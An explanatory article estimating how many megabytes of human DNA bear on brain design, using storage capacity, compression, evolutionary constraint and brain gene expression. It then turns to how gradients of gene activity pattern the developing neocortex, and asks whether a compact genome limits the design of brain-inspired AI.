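# How much of the human genome determines brain structure, and whether that limits the design of brain-inspired AI

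## Genes, the neocortex and the question of a bound

The human genome is the complete set of DNA in a human cell. One copy contains about 3 billion chemical letters of four kinds, which a computer can store in about the space of a compact disc. Every human brain develops from a fertilised egg that carries this DNA, and an adult brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) connections between its nerve cells. A plain list of those connections would take many thousands of times as much storage as the genome.

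In 1992 the geneticist Walter Gilbert predicted that people would one day hold up a compact disc of their own DNA sequence and say "Here is a human being; it's me!" Talbott (2010) quotes the line in *Getting Over the Code Delusion* as a sign of how much biologists then expected from the genetic code. A compact disc cannot hold a full description of anyone's brain, but it may hold enough to explain how brains develop their general structure. Two inferences about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual work humans can, start from this possibility. The first is that a fairly compact program would be enough for AGI, and the second is that any AGI would have to use an algorithm like the brain's.

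### DNA, genes and regulatory DNA

DNA is a long molecule shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two chemical units called bases that bond across the gap between the ladder's sides. The four bases are adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A bonds only with T, and C only with G, so the base on one side determines its partner. *Base Pair*, a reference entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, explains that this is why biologists write a DNA sequence as a single string of letters. Each base pair therefore counts as one letter position. The 3 billion positions lie on 23 chromosomes, which range from about 50 million to 300 million base pairs. Most cells carry two nearly identical copies of the genome, one from each parent, but estimates of its information usually count only one.

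A gene is a stretch of DNA that acts as a unit of inheritance, and most genes code for a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and then reads the RNA three letters at a time. Of the 64 possible triplets, 61 each stand for one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, and the other three mark where the protein ends. Humans have approximately 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to NHGRI's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*.

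Only about 1 percent of human DNA codes for protein, according to *What is noncoding DNA?*, a page on MedlinePlus, the US government's health information service. Some of the remainder is regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it. A promoter sits just ahead of a gene and is where the machinery that copies the gene into RNA attaches. Enhancers raise a gene's activity and silencers lower it, sometimes from far away along the strand, while some insulators stop an enhancer from acting on a gene. Other noncoding DNA produces useful RNA molecules or gives chromosomes their structure, and some has no known function.

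Regulation matters so much because, with few exceptions, all the cells of a body have the same DNA sequence. Different genes are active in a neuron than in a heart muscle cell. Talbott repeats an objection that the biologist F. R. Lillie made in 1927, that an unchanging set of genes cannot, by itself, explain the continuous change of development. Part of the answer is that many genes make products that regulate other genes, so the genes active in a cell at one moment help determine which are active the next. Talbott concludes that biologists must explain organisms from the whole downwards. The same facts also fit a narrower conclusion, that DNA does nothing outside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it. A comparison of the genome to a program therefore has to include the cell that runs it.

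### Neurons, synapses and the neocortex

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals, mostly on branching extensions called dendrites, and sends them along a fibre called an axon. A synapse is a contact site where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker, so *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes them as sites of storage as well as transmission.

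The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study that counted cell nuclei in the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the study's mean of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference and considers anything between 61 and 99 billion defensible. Roberto Lent, whose group supplied the data on the women, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He also stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is and recommends caution in using such estimates. The dispute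 hardly matters for a comparison with the genome, since the two ends of the range differ by less than a factor of two.

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, central to perception, language and planning. In humans it makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex, so counts of one are often used for the other. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) gives the cortex a surface of about 970 square centimetres and more than 180 distinct areas in each half of the brain.

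The cortical sheet is large but contains a minority of the brain's neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 19 percent, in the cerebral cortex, and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) surveys published figures, which range from 2.6 to 32 billion but mostly fall between 10 and 20 billion. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The brainstem and other deep regions have about 700 million in total.

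Synapses are harder to count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimated that five young men had an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex. The estimate multiplied the density of synapses in samples, measured under an electron microscope, by the volume of the neocortex. The entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in BioNumbers, a Harvard database, gives a similar total of 150 trillion, along with estimates of 20 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron.

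Figures for the whole brain vary more, because estimates of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to 30,000. Each synapse connects two neurons, so Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid double counting. This gives extremes of about 15 trillion and 2,000 trillion synapses. If the direct counts are right, the low extreme must be wrong, because it is far below the number in the neocortex alone. The round figure of 10¹⁴ is a fair order-of-magnitude estimate for the neocortex but probably too low for the whole brain.

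### Bits, bytes and description length

A bit is the information in a choice between two options, such as 0 and 1. Eight bits make a byte, and a million bytes make a megabyte. A base pair is one of four options, so it can hold at most two bits, and the 3 billion base pairs of a genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A compact disc holds about 747 megabytes, according to Duke University's *Genome Revolution* course, so the genome would just about fill Gilbert's disc.

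That number is a storage capacity. People often treat it as though it also measured how much of the sequence matters, or how complicated the sequence is, and these are different quantities. A string of twenty letters is enough to pull them apart:

ACACACACACACACACACAC

A string of twenty DNA letters has a storage capacity of 20 × 2 = 40 bits, or five bytes, even if the string is meaningless.

Functional information measures how much of the string has to be right for it to work. Suppose a transcription factor attaches to this stretch whenever the first six letters are ACACAC, and the other fourteen letters make no difference to the organism. Then only one string in 4,096 (4⁶) would work. The functional information is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction, which is 12 bits. If two different letters worked equally well at one of the six positions, that position would contribute one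 bit instead of two.

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program that produces an object on a given machine. For example, a machine might take the instruction AC*10 to mean "write AC ten times". At one byte per character, this five-character instruction takes up 40 bits. The 20 letters it produces also have a storage capacity of 40 bits, at two bits each, so the instruction saves no space. With a million repetitions, the string would have a storage capacity of 4 million bits, while the instruction AC*1000000 would take up only 80 bits.

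Most strings cannot be compressed this way. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Description length also depends on the machine that runs the program. But a program that translates one machine's instructions into another's has a fixed size, so description lengths on two general-purpose machines differ by at most the size of the translator. That difference may be negligible when descriptions run to millions of bits, but it can change the result when they are only forty bits long. No general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary object, but the size of any program that produces the object is an upper bound on its description length.

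A long random stretch of DNA that does nothing has a description length close to its storage capacity but no functional information. Real genomes also contain plenty of repetition, and Michael Nielsen acknowledges that this makes two bits per base pair an overestimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He uses the figure anyway because he wants an upper bound, and an overestimate still provides one.

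### Innate design and learned content

The adult brain's wiring reflects both innate design, meaning the structure and learning rules that a brain has through development, and learned content, which experience adds. Neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) collects cases that help separate the two. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of the other, the pups still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. They can't have learned the pattern from their foster mothers, so the difference is innate.

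Most cases combine innate and learned elements. The hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, contains place cells, neurons that each become active when the animal enters a particular spot. Young rats form a map of such spots the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, which suggests that the capacity to make maps is innate. The contents of the map are learned and change with each new environment. The same is true of how monkeys respond to faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but monkeys have to learn which face belongs to whom.

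Humans have an unusually long period in which learning can shape the brain. Changeux and colleagues describe a period after birth, lasting up to 15 years or more, in which the brain grows about fivefold and keeps some synapses while losing others. The number of synapses in an adult brain therefore partly reflects years of experience, so the genome does not need to specify every one.

AI researchers make a corresponding distinction between a learning algorithm and the weights it produces. An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers, mostly connection strengths, that training adjusts, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts them in response to data. For a network of N units in which every unit connects to every other, Zador counts N² connection strengths plus one threshold for each unit, or N + N² numbers in all. A thousand units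 need 1,001,000 numbers, and a hundred thousand need about 10 billion. The algorithm can be the same few lines of code in both cases.

The extra information in the weights comes from the data and the network's random starting values. Someone with the algorithm, the starting values and all the data could regenerate the weights exactly, so the weights have a short description given those things, though they may need a very long one without the data. In a brain, the strengths of the synapses are the nearest counterpart to the weights, and the rules by which synapses change are the counterpart to the algorithm.

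Neuroscientists use "learning" only for changes that come from an individual's experience, while in machine learning the word covers any extraction of patterns from data into a network's parameters. A trained network's weights may therefore have to supply what an animal inherits as well as what it learns, so comparing them only with what the animal learns would be a mistake.

### Two questions and two senses of "bound"

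How much DNA specifies the brain's innate design is a biological question. Whether the answer limits what an AI must look like is a separate question, and it is easy to get wrong because "bound" can mean two things.

Nielsen's argument in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses "bound" in the first sense, an upper limit on the complexity of the simplest sufficient design. The genome cannot list every connection, so it must specify the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, which are evidently enough for a person to become intelligent with a healthy upbringing. If so, at least one sufficient design has a description no longer than the relevant part of the genome, given a machine to run it and experience to learn from. The cell is part of that machine and is very different from a computer, so a separate argument is needed to establish how well the limit applies to AI. The limit also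 doesn't provide a way to find the design.

A bound in the other sense is a requirement that every design must meet. Zador ends with a claim of this kind about general intelligence: "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He answers the objection that aeroplanes fly without being built like birds by saying that an aeroplane is faster and flies further than a bird but can't dive into the water for a fish. What people call general intelligence, he argues, is a similarly specialised set of human abilities. This argument depends on how narrowly the task is defined, not on the size of the genome. Zador also supported his claim by noting that neural networks in 2019 fell well short of a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but they no longer do.

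The twenty-letter string shows why the requirement does not follow from the upper limit. AC*10 produces the string on the imaginary machine, so five characters are enough. Other programs could produce it too, by writing out the letters one at a time or through some pointless calculation with prime numbers. In the same way, a small genome could show that a compact design for intelligence exists without showing that quite different designs would fail. That would take evidence about the alternatives. The upper limit does get tighter as the amount of DNA that bears on the brain gets smaller.

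## How much DNA has a function, and how much of it concerns the brain

The genome's total storage capacity is the loosest upper limit on what DNA could specify about the brain, because some DNA is repetitive, some does nothing, and some has nothing to do with the brain.

### The genome in megabytes

The first complete human sequence is slightly longer than the 3 billion base pairs behind the figure of 750 megabytes. It has 3,117,275,501 base pairs, with both the X and the Y chromosome included, according to *Exploring the Multifractal Behavior of the Human Genome T2T-CHM13v2.0* (2024). For 3.1 billion base pairs, the arithmetic is:

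3,100,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,200,000,000 bits

6,200,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 775,000,000 bytes, or 775 megabytes

People often give the genome's size as 3 gigabytes instead, which is its size as a text file. Geneticists usually exchange sequences in a text format called FASTA, which uses one byte per letter, enough to distinguish 256 symbols, although DNA has only four. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), which tests how well language models compress data by writing short programs, draws on 3.1 gigabytes of human DNA in this format. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) describes a DNA compressor that starts by storing each letter in two bits, which alone shrinks the text by 75 percent without losing any information.

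The second parental copy adds little information, because it nearly repeats the first. One person's genome typically differs from a reference human genome by about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 percent, according to a survey that Szewczyk and Rahmann cite. Anyone who has the reference needs only a list of these differences to reconstruct the person's genome. An existing tool compresses such a list to about 4 megabytes, and *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) describes a way to shrink it by another 11 percent. A person's two parental copies differ by a similar amount, so the second adds only a few megabytes to the description length.

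### What compression achieves

A four-megabyte list is useless without the reference genome, so its size is little evidence of how far a genome can be compressed on its own. Ordinary file compressors do little or no better than storing each letter in two bits. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, ran more than twenty of them on the first 250 million letters of the complete human genome. The common program gzip needed 2.40 bits per letter, and the best program needed 1.85.

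A program like gzip looks for exact copies, and it finds few long ones in human DNA because most of the repeats are inexact. Cao, Dix and colleagues (2007), in *A Simple Statistical Algorithm for Biological Sequence Compression*, put the repetitive share of human DNA at 55 percent. The Alu family, for example, consists of stretches about 300 letters long, and a typical member matches the family's consensus sequence at only about 87 percent of positions.

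Compressors designed for DNA work by predicting the next letter. If a model gives that letter a probability *p*, storing it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is two bits when all four letters are equally likely and zero when the letter is certain. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) combines many such models. Some learn which letter tends to follow the last few. Others, called repeat models, find an earlier stretch that resembles the current one and predict the letter that came next there. After *h* correct predictions and *m* wrong ones, a repeat model gives its predicted letter a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *m* + 2) and divides the remainder equally among the other three.

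Suppose a repeat model has predicted 100 letters from an earlier stretch of DNA, 87 of them correctly. It assigns its next prediction a probability of 88/102, or about 0.86. Encoding the next letter then takes 0.21 bits if the prediction is correct and 4.45 bits if it is wrong. If 87 percent of predictions continue to be correct, the repeat takes an average of 0.76 bits per letter, which is still more than a third of the space it would need at two bits per letter.

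With these methods, Sousa and colleagues compressed the complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, or 1.38 bits per letter, the best result on a public benchmark at the time. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* reports 1.47 bits per letter, or about 573 megabytes, for a small language model trained on DNA from many species. A description length must also include the decompressor, which for a language model means its weights.

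Compression removes repetition but not functionless DNA that random mutations have scrambled, which hardly compresses. Protein-coding DNA, some of the most important in the genome, hardly compresses either. *Significantly lower entropy estimates for natural DNA sequences*, a 1999 paper, got human coding sequences down to between 1.84 and 1.87 bits per letter by predicting the next amino acid and then the triplet that codes for it.

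Fifty megabytes is a much better guess at the amount of DNA whose sequence matters than at the size of the compressed genome, though people often give it as the latter. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as the compressed size to estimate the complexity of the brain's design. Compressing the genome that far would mean storing each letter in an average of 0.13 bits, and the 539-megabyte file is almost eleven times as large. Nobody can prove that a 50-megabyte program that outputs the genome doesn't exist, but it would have to reproduce the results of many millions of years of random mutation, most of which follow no pattern.

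### Biochemical activity

Published estimates of how much of the genome is functional range from a few percent to 80 percent, largely because they measure different things. The highest comes from ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), an international project that catalogues biochemical activity along the genome. In 2012 ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one biochemical event, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attach to it, in at least one type of cell. By that definition, about 620 of the genome's 775 megabytes are functional.

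The weakness of this method is that biochemical activity may not matter to the organism. For example, a protein can attach to a stretch of DNA without affecting how the organism works. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, estimated how often new mutations are harmful in regions that biochemical marks identify as regulatory. In active enhancers, 91 percent of mutations were neutral, meaning they had almost no effect on survival and reproduction. In promoters, about 30 percent were harmful. Function is therefore more common in regions with these marks, but most of the DNA letters there can change with little or no effect.

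### Mutational load

The evolutionary biologist Dan Graur argued in 2017 that the human genome cannot be 80 percent functional because people don't have enough children. Every child has some new mutations, and the larger the functional share of the genome, the more of these mutations do harm. To keep harmful mutations from accumulating, more people would then have to die early or remain childless. According to Grens, in *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional*, Graur calculated that if 80 percent of the genome were functional, each couple would need an average of 15 children, and all but two of them would have to die or fail to reproduce.

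In the textbook version of this argument, *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per child. If the mutations do their harm independently, the population's average reproductive success settles at e^(−*U*) times that of a person with no harmful mutations. A couple then needs 2e^*U* children to replace itself. Fifteen children correspond to a *U* of about 2. If the functional share falls from 80 to 25 percent, *U* falls by the same proportion, to about 0.63, and a couple needs just under four children. Graur set the ceiling on the functional share at 25 percent, which is 194 megabytes.

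This ceiling depends on the assumption of independence. If people with the largest number of harmful mutations do disproportionately badly, each death removes many of those mutations at once, and the population can sustain a larger functional share with fewer births. The ceiling also depends on the mutation rate and on how often a mutation in functional DNA does harm. Because it is only an upper limit, it is compatible with a functional share of either 8 or 24 percent.

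### Evolutionary constraint

Researchers can estimate the functional share of the genome from evolutionary constraint. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but harmful ones tend to die out, so functional DNA changes more slowly than it would by chance. To measure this, researchers align the genomes of different species and look for parts that have changed more slowly than DNA they believe evolves without selection.

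Rands and colleagues did this in 2014 with insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove letters. In *8.2% of the Human genome is constrained*, they compared pairs of mammals and measured how much DNA had fewer of these mutations than expected in both. Closely related pairs shared more constrained noncoding DNA than distant pairs did, which suggests that noncoding DNA gains and loses functions fairly quickly. The team estimated that half of today's constrained noncoding DNA had been gained or lost over roughly 130 million years, compared with more than a billion years for protein-coding DNA. They extrapolated from these rates to estimate that 8.2 percent of the human genome (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent) is now under constraint, or 64 megabytes (range 55 to 71).

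For the Zoonomia project, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each position in the human genome by how slowly its DNA letter had changed. They compared these scores with those of ancestral repeats, old repetitive sequences that probably have no function. The genome had more slowly changing positions than the repeats would predict, and the excess was at least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7 percent of the genome. At two bits each, these positions hold 83 megabytes.

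A surplus shows how many positions are under constraint but not which ones. Christmas and colleagues could individually identify only 101 million, or 3.26 percent of the genome, when they allowed 5 percent of the identifications to be false. Those positions hold about 25 megabytes. When the team allowed 20 percent to be false, the share rose to 7.56 percent, or 59 megabytes. About 80 percent of the 101 million positions lie outside protein-coding DNA, and half have no annotation in ENCODE's catalogue. The catalogue therefore leaves out many positions that matter, even though ENCODE's 80 percent figure is far too high as a measure of function.

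The main weakness of the 10.7 percent figure is its dependence on the ancestral repeats. Drawing different samples of them hardly changed the result, but if repeats in general are less free to change than the team assumed, every sample will be biased in the same way. The amount of constraint the method detects also depends on which species are in the data. When the team started from the mouse genome instead, the minimum was 9.0 percent, and they could not tell whether a smaller share of mouse DNA is constrained or the alignment just includes fewer close relatives of mice.

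### Function that evolved recently

A comparison across all mammals can miss a position that became important only in primates, because it changed freely in every other lineage. Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2 percent of the genome, about 17 megabytes, had stayed constrained in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. If their estimate of how much human DNA is constrained today is right, a list of the DNA constrained in both species would omit nearly three quarters of the DNA that now matters in humans.

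Di and colleagues avoided this problem by studying variation among living people. Harmful mutations rarely become common, so a region where mutations do harm has an excess of rare variants. The team used this pattern to estimate how many new mutations reduce reproductive success by more than one part in 100,000. They used nearby DNA with little biochemical activity as a neutral baseline and adjusted for differences in mutation rate. They estimated that 9.0 to 9.2 percent of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful. The method slightly overestimated the harm in simulations, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 7.7 percent. These percentages of noncoding DNA correspond to about 59 to 71 megabytes, and the 1 percent of the genome that codes for protein could add at most 8 more.

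The study also found that the older method misses many harmful mutations, since the 5 percent of noncoding positions that had changed least across mammals accounted for only about 14 percent of them. Some positions showed no constraint across mammals as a whole but were among the most constrained in primates, and about half of the mutations at those positions were harmful in humans. But most of the harmful mutations were only weakly harmful, so the total depends on where one draws the line between harmful and neutral.

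The three constraint estimates all fall between about 8 and 11 percent, even though they use different kinds of mutation over very different spans of time. That makes them much more convincing than ENCODE's 80 percent as a measure of how much of the genome matters. They still differ somewhat, and the 10.7 percent minimum is above the whole range that Rands and colleagues gave.

### Why two bits per position is too many

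All of these conversions to megabytes count two bits for each functional position, which assumes that only one of the four letters works there. In protein-coding DNA, a triplet of letters can hold six bits, but choosing one of 20 amino acids takes only log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. At some positions in a triplet, any of the four letters gives the same amino acid. Christmas and colleagues detected constraint at 18.5 percent of those positions, compared with 74.1 percent of the positions where every change alters the protein.

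Regulatory DNA tolerates even more change. Even among the noncoding positions that had changed least across primates, Di and colleagues estimated that only 55 percent of mutations do harm. Each position has three possible mutations, so if all are equally likely, an average of 1.65 per position are harmful. The amount of information depends on how the harmful mutations are distributed across positions. If 55 percent of the positions tolerate no change and the others tolerate any change, the average is 1.1 bits per position. If every position has either one or two harmful mutations, it is 0.8 bits.

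About one bit per constrained position is therefore more realistic than two, and would reduce the 64 and 83 megabytes to roughly 32 and 42. This is still a rough estimate because it treats each letter as either working or failing, while most harmful mutations in noncoding DNA have only a slight effect.

### The brain's share

No one has divided functional DNA by organ. The nearest substitute is a count of the genes that each organ's cells express, or copy into RNA. The Human Protein Atlas, a database, defines a gene as expressed in the brain if its RNA exceeds a fixed threshold in at least one brain region. Its *The human brain proteome* counts 15,331 such genes out of 20,162, or 76 percent.

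Expression in the brain is, on its own, weak evidence that a gene does anything there. Gaudel, Guiraudie-Capraz and Féron (2021), in *Limbic Expression of mRNA Coding for Chemoreceptors in Human Brain*, found that brain tissue contained RNA from 376 of the 396 human smell-receptor genes, mostly in small amounts. Some of these genes may well have a use there, but it would be surprising if all 376 did.

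A stricter count includes only genes whose expression is elevated in the brain. The Human Protein Atlas lists 2,197, or 11 percent of all protein-coding genes. For 475 of these, RNA levels are at least four times as high in the brain as in any other tissue. For another 457, levels are at least four times as high in a group of two to five tissues that includes the brain as in any tissue outside the group. For the remaining 1,265, the level in the brain is at least four times the average across tissues. Only 97 genes passed the detection threshold in the brain and nowhere else.

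The number depends on the data and the criterion. Gaudel and colleagues used an earlier version of the Atlas, which had 1,460 elevated genes. Davis, Bilancia and colleagues (2022) used a list of 2,442 in *NeuroSCORE is a genome-wide omics-based model that identifies candidate disease genes*. They also counted 6,069 genes with fairly strong expression in the brain, close to a third of the total.

Davis and colleagues also found evidence that the brain depends on many genes outside the list of elevated genes. They gave each gene up to five points for properties common among genes behind nervous system disorders, such as strong expression in the brain and few damaging variants in the general population. Of the 1,601 genes with three or more points, only 301 were on that list. Many of the rest do general work that other organs also need, such as editing RNA or repackaging DNA. A fault in one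 of these genes can disrupt the brain even though the gene is just as active elsewhere.

Some genes work in several organs, so the brain's share of the genome depends on how those genes are counted. The gene AQP4, for example, makes a channel that carries water through cell membranes in both the brain and the lungs. One method would count such a gene in full for each organ, in which case the organs' shares would add up to far more than 100 percent. Another would count only the DNA that the brain needs and the rest of the body does not, which would exclude AQP4. The first method is safer for setting an upper limit on the brain's innate design, because it includes everything the brain depends on.

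Because most functional DNA is noncoding, converting either gene count into megabytes requires assuming that regulatory DNA divides among organs in the same proportions as genes do. Nobody knows whether this is true. If it is, the 76 percent of genes expressed in the brain would correspond to 48 to 63 megabytes of the constrained DNA, and the 11 percent with elevated expression to 7 to 9 megabytes. The Atlas also relies mainly on adult tissue, so it can miss genes that are active only while the brain is forming, and those genes matter a great deal for innate design.

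Nobody appears to have measured a share for the neocortex alone, but the Human Protein Atlas compares 17,832 genes across brain regions, including the cerebral cortex. Of these genes, 94 percent were not markedly more active in any one region. The cerebellum had the most genes with at least four times as much RNA as in any other region. It had 64, so the cerebral cortex has at most that many. The neocortex needs more than 64 genes and shares nearly all the genes it needs with the rest of the brain, so what sets it apart must depend largely on when, where and how strongly those genes are active.

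The table lists the estimates from loosest to tightest. All rows except the first three include an estimate of harm or constraint. The rows for elevated genes leave out shared DNA that the brain also needs, so they are not safe upper limits on the amount of DNA involved in the brain's design.

| Estimate | Megabytes | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity of one copy | 775 | Length of the genome | Every position holds the maximum of two bits |
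| DNA with biochemical activity (ENCODE, 80%) | 620 | Activity in at least one type of cell | Activity implies function; two bits per position |
| Smallest published lossless file | 539 | File size | Every letter is worth keeping |
| Ceiling from mutational load (Graur, 25%) | 194 | Mutation and birth rates | Mutations do harm independently; two bits per position |
| Constraint across 240 mammals (Zoonomia, at least 10.7%) | 83 | Rate of change at each position | Ancestral repeats evolve freely; two bits per position |
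| Harmful mutations in living people (7.7–9.2% of noncoding DNA) | 59–71 | Frequency of variants | A model of selection; two bits per position |
| Constraint on insertions and deletions (Rands, 8.2%) | 64 | Changes between pairs of mammals | Extrapolation to the present; two bits per position |
| Constrained DNA, reduced to the share of genes with expression in the brain (76%) | 48–63 | Constraint and gene counts | Functional DNA divides among organs as genes do; two bits per position |
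| All constrained DNA at one bit per position | 32–42 | Constraint | One bit is a fair average |
| Positions with individually detectable constraint (3.26%) | 25 | Rate of change at each position | Other positions don't matter; two bits per position |
| Constrained DNA, reduced to the share of genes with elevated expression in the brain (11%) | 7–9 | Constraint and gene counts | Shared genes don't count; DNA divides as genes do; two bits per position |
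| The same at one bit per position | about 4 | Constraint and gene counts | As in the row above, but with one bit per position |
| Neocortex alone | unknown | No share of functional DNA | No basis for a figure |

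## How genes build a neocortex

The patterns of gene activity that distinguish the neocortex form in the embryo. The neocortex begins as a thin, uniform-looking sheet of progenitor cells, the dividing cells that produce neurons. Areas, layers and long-distance connections then form over several months in humans and a few weeks in mice. Most of the evidence about what causes these structures to form comes from mice, because researchers can add or remove a gene in a mouse embryo and see what changes.

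### Gradients and the boundaries between areas

Small groups of cells around the edges of the sheet release morphogens, signalling proteins that affect a cell differently at different concentrations. Cells at the front release the morphogen Fgf8, and cells along an inner edge, the cortical hem, release two families of morphogens, the Wnts and the Bmps (reviewed in Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025, *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*). Each morphogen thins out as it spreads, so its concentration around a cell depends on the cell's distance from the source.

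Cells respond by making more or less of particular transcription factors. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action*, Fgf8 raises production of Sp8 and lowers that of Emx2 and COUP-TFI, which would otherwise give cells the character of areas at the back. Another factor, Pax6, is most abundant towards the front and outer side of the sheet, where Emx2 is scarce. Pax6 and Emx2 also suppress each other (*Multiple Functions of the Dmrt Genes*), which should sharpen the contrast between the two ends.

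A simplified case shows how a gradient can place a boundary. Suppose that the concentration of a morphogen halves with every 0.2 millimetres from its source, and that a gene is active wherever the concentration is above one eighth of its level at the source. An eighth is three halvings, so the gene is active in a band 0.6 millimetres wide. If the source doubles its output and the threshold stays the same, the band widens by 0.2 millimetres, to 0.8. In general, the width is *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*), where *h* is the halving distance, *C* the concentration at the source and *T* the threshold. The genome specifies the morphogen and, through the regulatory DNA of the responding gene, the threshold. The position of the boundary results from diffusion through tissue of a certain size and is not encoded in any stretch of DNA. In real tissue, the effect of a morphogen also depends on the type of cell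 and the stage of development.

Experiments on mouse embryos fit this account well. Extra Fgf8 enlarged the frontal areas and shrank those behind them, while reducing Fgf8 moved the boundaries between areas forward. In mice without Emx2, the areas towards the front and outer side of the cortex were larger than normal, and in mice without Pax6 they were smaller. Loss of COUP-TFI in the cortex had an even larger effect, with the main motor area expanding massively into territory that normally processes touch.

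When researchers added a second source of Fgf8 at the back of the sheet, the embryos grew a partial second copy of the barrel field, the region where a mouse has a separate cluster of cells for each whisker. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues report that incoming sensory fibres also connected to the copy. A second source would be enough to produce this copy if cells respond to local concentrations of Fgf8. The result is harder to explain if the genome lists each area with its position, because that list would have no entry for a second barrel field.

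Human tissue responds similarly. In *Establishing Area-Specific Brain Organoids Through Transcription Factor-Mediated Patterning*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) grew organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, from stem cells. They boosted one transcription factor for five days and later counted cells with markers typical of the front or back of the cortex. Boosting SP9 raised the share of cells with a front marker from 23 to 40 percent, and boosting DMRTA2 raised the share with a back marker from 62 to 72 percent. The boosts were very large, to about 103 and 63 times the levels in untreated organoids, so the experiment shows that one factor can bias tissue identity but not how much it contributes in an embryo.

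### Cell division, migration and layers

The progenitors line the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. New neurons leave this lining and climb outwards along radial glia, long progenitor cells that act as scaffolding. Each round of division can double the number of progenitors, so a gene that changes when division stops can greatly change the number of neurons without specifying each one.

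Gene activity varies with place and time throughout this process. In *Molecular signatures of cortical expansion in the human foetal brain*, Ball, Oldham and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,771 genes in four fetal brains between 15 and 21 weeks after conception. The activity of 2,145 of these genes, about a quarter, varied with tissue depth, region and age. They also found that regional differences in the timing of neuron production matched differences in how fast the cortex later expanded.

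The layers of the cortex form from the inside out. The earliest neurons form the deep layers, and later ones move past them to form the layers above. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, followed this in fetal tissue from ten individuals, covering eight cortical areas and seven time points. They used fluorescent probes that attach to the RNA of chosen genes, mostly a panel of 300, to record which of those genes were active in each of more than 18 million cells. The cells stayed in place in the tissue, whereas other methods usually break the tissue apart and lose track of where each cell was.

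Layers 4 to 6 were already distinguishable at week 15 of gestation, layers 3 to 6 at week 20, and all six at week 22, but the layers looked alike under an ordinary microscope until week 34. Neurons therefore acquire much of their layer identity roughly as the layers form, about three months before the differences become visible.

A neuron's final position also influences what it becomes. *Thalamocortical axons control the cytoarchitecture of neocortical layers* cites an experiment in which researchers reduced the activity of the gene *Protocadherin 20*. Neurons headed for layer 4 ended up in layers 2 and 3 instead and took on the characteristics of neurons there. The genome supplies the molecules and a rough schedule, but part of each neuron's identity comes from its surroundings.

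### Protomap and protocortex

Gradients in the progenitor sheet suggest that the cortex is roughly divided into areas before any signals arrive from elsewhere. This is neuroscientist Pasko Rakic's protomap hypothesis, in which progenitors in different regions already differ and pass their regional identity on to the neurons they produce. In the rival protocortex hypothesis, cortical neurons start out as a uniform sheet, and incoming fibres later turn parts of it into distinct areas. Most of these fibres come from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin.

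Mice without the gene *Gbx2* provide some of the best evidence for a protomap. Their thalamus develops abnormally and its fibres do not reach the cortex, but the broad divisions of the cortex still appear. But these mice die around birth, so the experiment cannot show whether the areas would have matured properly.

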